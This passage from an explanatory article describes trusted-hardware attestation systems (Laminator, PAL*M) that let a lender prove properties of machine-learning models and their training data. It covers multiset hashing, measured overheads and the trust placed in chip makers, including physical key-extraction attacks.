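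| Claim | Signed statements | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | File D has this share of women; training on D produced model M | Hash of D |
| Accuracy | Model M scored this accuracy on test set T | Hashes of M and T |
| Serving | Model M turned this input into this answer | Hash of M |

This scheme works for any property that a Python program can compute, so adding a new property takes far less work than designing a new proof system. The hardware only guarantees that the program ran as written, so it doesn't prevent data forging. The verifier should therefore supply test set T only after the lender has fixed the hash of M.

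For the census classifiers, hashing and signing added 0.36% to the time needed to measure the data, 0.2–0.3% to training and 0.3–0.35% to the accuracy test. These percentages are especially low because each total includes about 10 seconds of data preparation. For the data measurement, hashing and signing took 36 milliseconds, which the lender would hardly notice, though counting the women took only 4 milliseconds.

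The smaller census classifier takes 0.75 milliseconds to produce a single answer, and attestation adds about 30 milliseconds, 40 times as long as the answer itself. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the enclave create its own signing key when it starts. The hardware attests this key once, and the enclave then signs each answer in software. This cuts the added time to 0.88 milliseconds. The paper lists this overhead as 1.17%, but 0.88 milliseconds on top of 0.75 is 117%. Across all six models tested, the overhead with this method is 17% to 117%, not the 0.2% to 1.2% in the paper. An added delay of under a millisecond is still acceptable for a loan application.

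Laminator runs on ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models. Training a text classifier with only 2 million weights took 59 hours.

### Large models and data on disk

*PAL\*M*, by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), extends the approach to language models. It uses Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine instead of one program, and NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that can produce signed evidence about its own firmware and settings. The processor and GPU set up a protected connection before work begins. The processor's signed report includes the GPU's evidence, so a verifier would notice if the prover used an unprotected GPU.

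Large training sets cause another difficulty. They often don't fit into protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after the system has hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. The system instead uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes modulo a large prime q:

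MSH = h(d₁) · h(d₂) · … · h(dₙ) mod q.

With q = 101 and record hashes of 5, 7 and 9, the product is 315, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by q, regardless of the order of the records. Replacing the third record with one whose hash is 10 changes the remainder to 47. Each hash also covers the record's position in the file, so the owner can't hand over a different record from the one requested.

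The real prime has 2,048 bits, and processing one record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. This is a small addition in training, where the model takes much longer to learn from each record, but a large one when the program only counts something. The abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the paper divides the extra time by the total time including attestation. Dividing by the time without attestation, as is usual, gives higher figures.

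| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.6 min | 401.7 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
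| Measuring the make-up of a text collection on disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Proof for a single answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Hashing the 15-gigabyte model takes most of the extra time for a single answer. In a chat session, the system hashes the model once for all 50 questions. A dataset also needs to be measured only once if the lender reuses the result for later models.

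The comparison runs also used the protected mode, so the table excludes that mode's overhead. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for trusted execution on an H100. Even with that added to the overhead in the table, attested training takes far less than twice as long as ordinary training, while a zero-knowledge proof of one inference takes dozens of times as long as the inference.

*PAL\*M* has so far run on a single GPU, so its measured overheads don't yet apply to the largest language models, which are trained on thousands. Chantasantitam and colleagues think several machines could each attest their share of the data and combine the multiset hashes, but they leave open how to deal with a machine that misbehaves.

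### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who accepts such a signature trusts Intel to have designed the processor correctly and protected its keys, and trusts NVIDIA to have done the same for the GPU. The verifier also trusts whoever approved the measuring program and supplied the reference hashes. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a formal description of a protocol. They confirmed that the machine's owner can't forge or replay a report, assuming the hardware works as described.

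Anyone who extracts one valid signing key from the trusted hardware can sign any statement about any model, and a verifier can't distinguish the result from a genuine report. As with a broken commitment scheme, older reports also lose their value unless the verifier can tell when they were made.

*PAL\*M* excludes side channels and physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory bus or swapping the GPU, from its threat model. *LAMINATOR* points out that leaked training data wouldn't make an attestation false but a leaked signing key would, and it leaves the protection of keys to the manufacturers. In October 2025, researchers reported using an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from fully updated Intel machines with a memory-bus device costing under $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

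This exclusion matters more for attestation than for most other uses of the technology. A hospital that rents a protected machine mainly worries about outsiders and other tenants, who can't open the case. In attestation, the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine and keep it in its server room for years. A regulator should therefore be wary of reports from hardware that the lender controls.

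The lender could rent the machine instead. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure support GPUs with trusted execution. The lender then has no physical access to the machine, and the cloud company has no obvious reason to falsify a statement about the share of women in a loan file. However, the lender's records and weights are now on another company's hardware, where they could leak through side channels.

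Companies have begun to use or study parts of these systems. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a research report in 2025 on running models inside protected virtual machines. Duddu and colleagues cite Mozilla's work on browser statistics as a practical example of computing on data split between independent servers. Both projects concern the confidentiality of data. *Laminator*, *PAL\*M* and *IMMACULATE*, which attest properties of models to a verifier, are still research prototypes.
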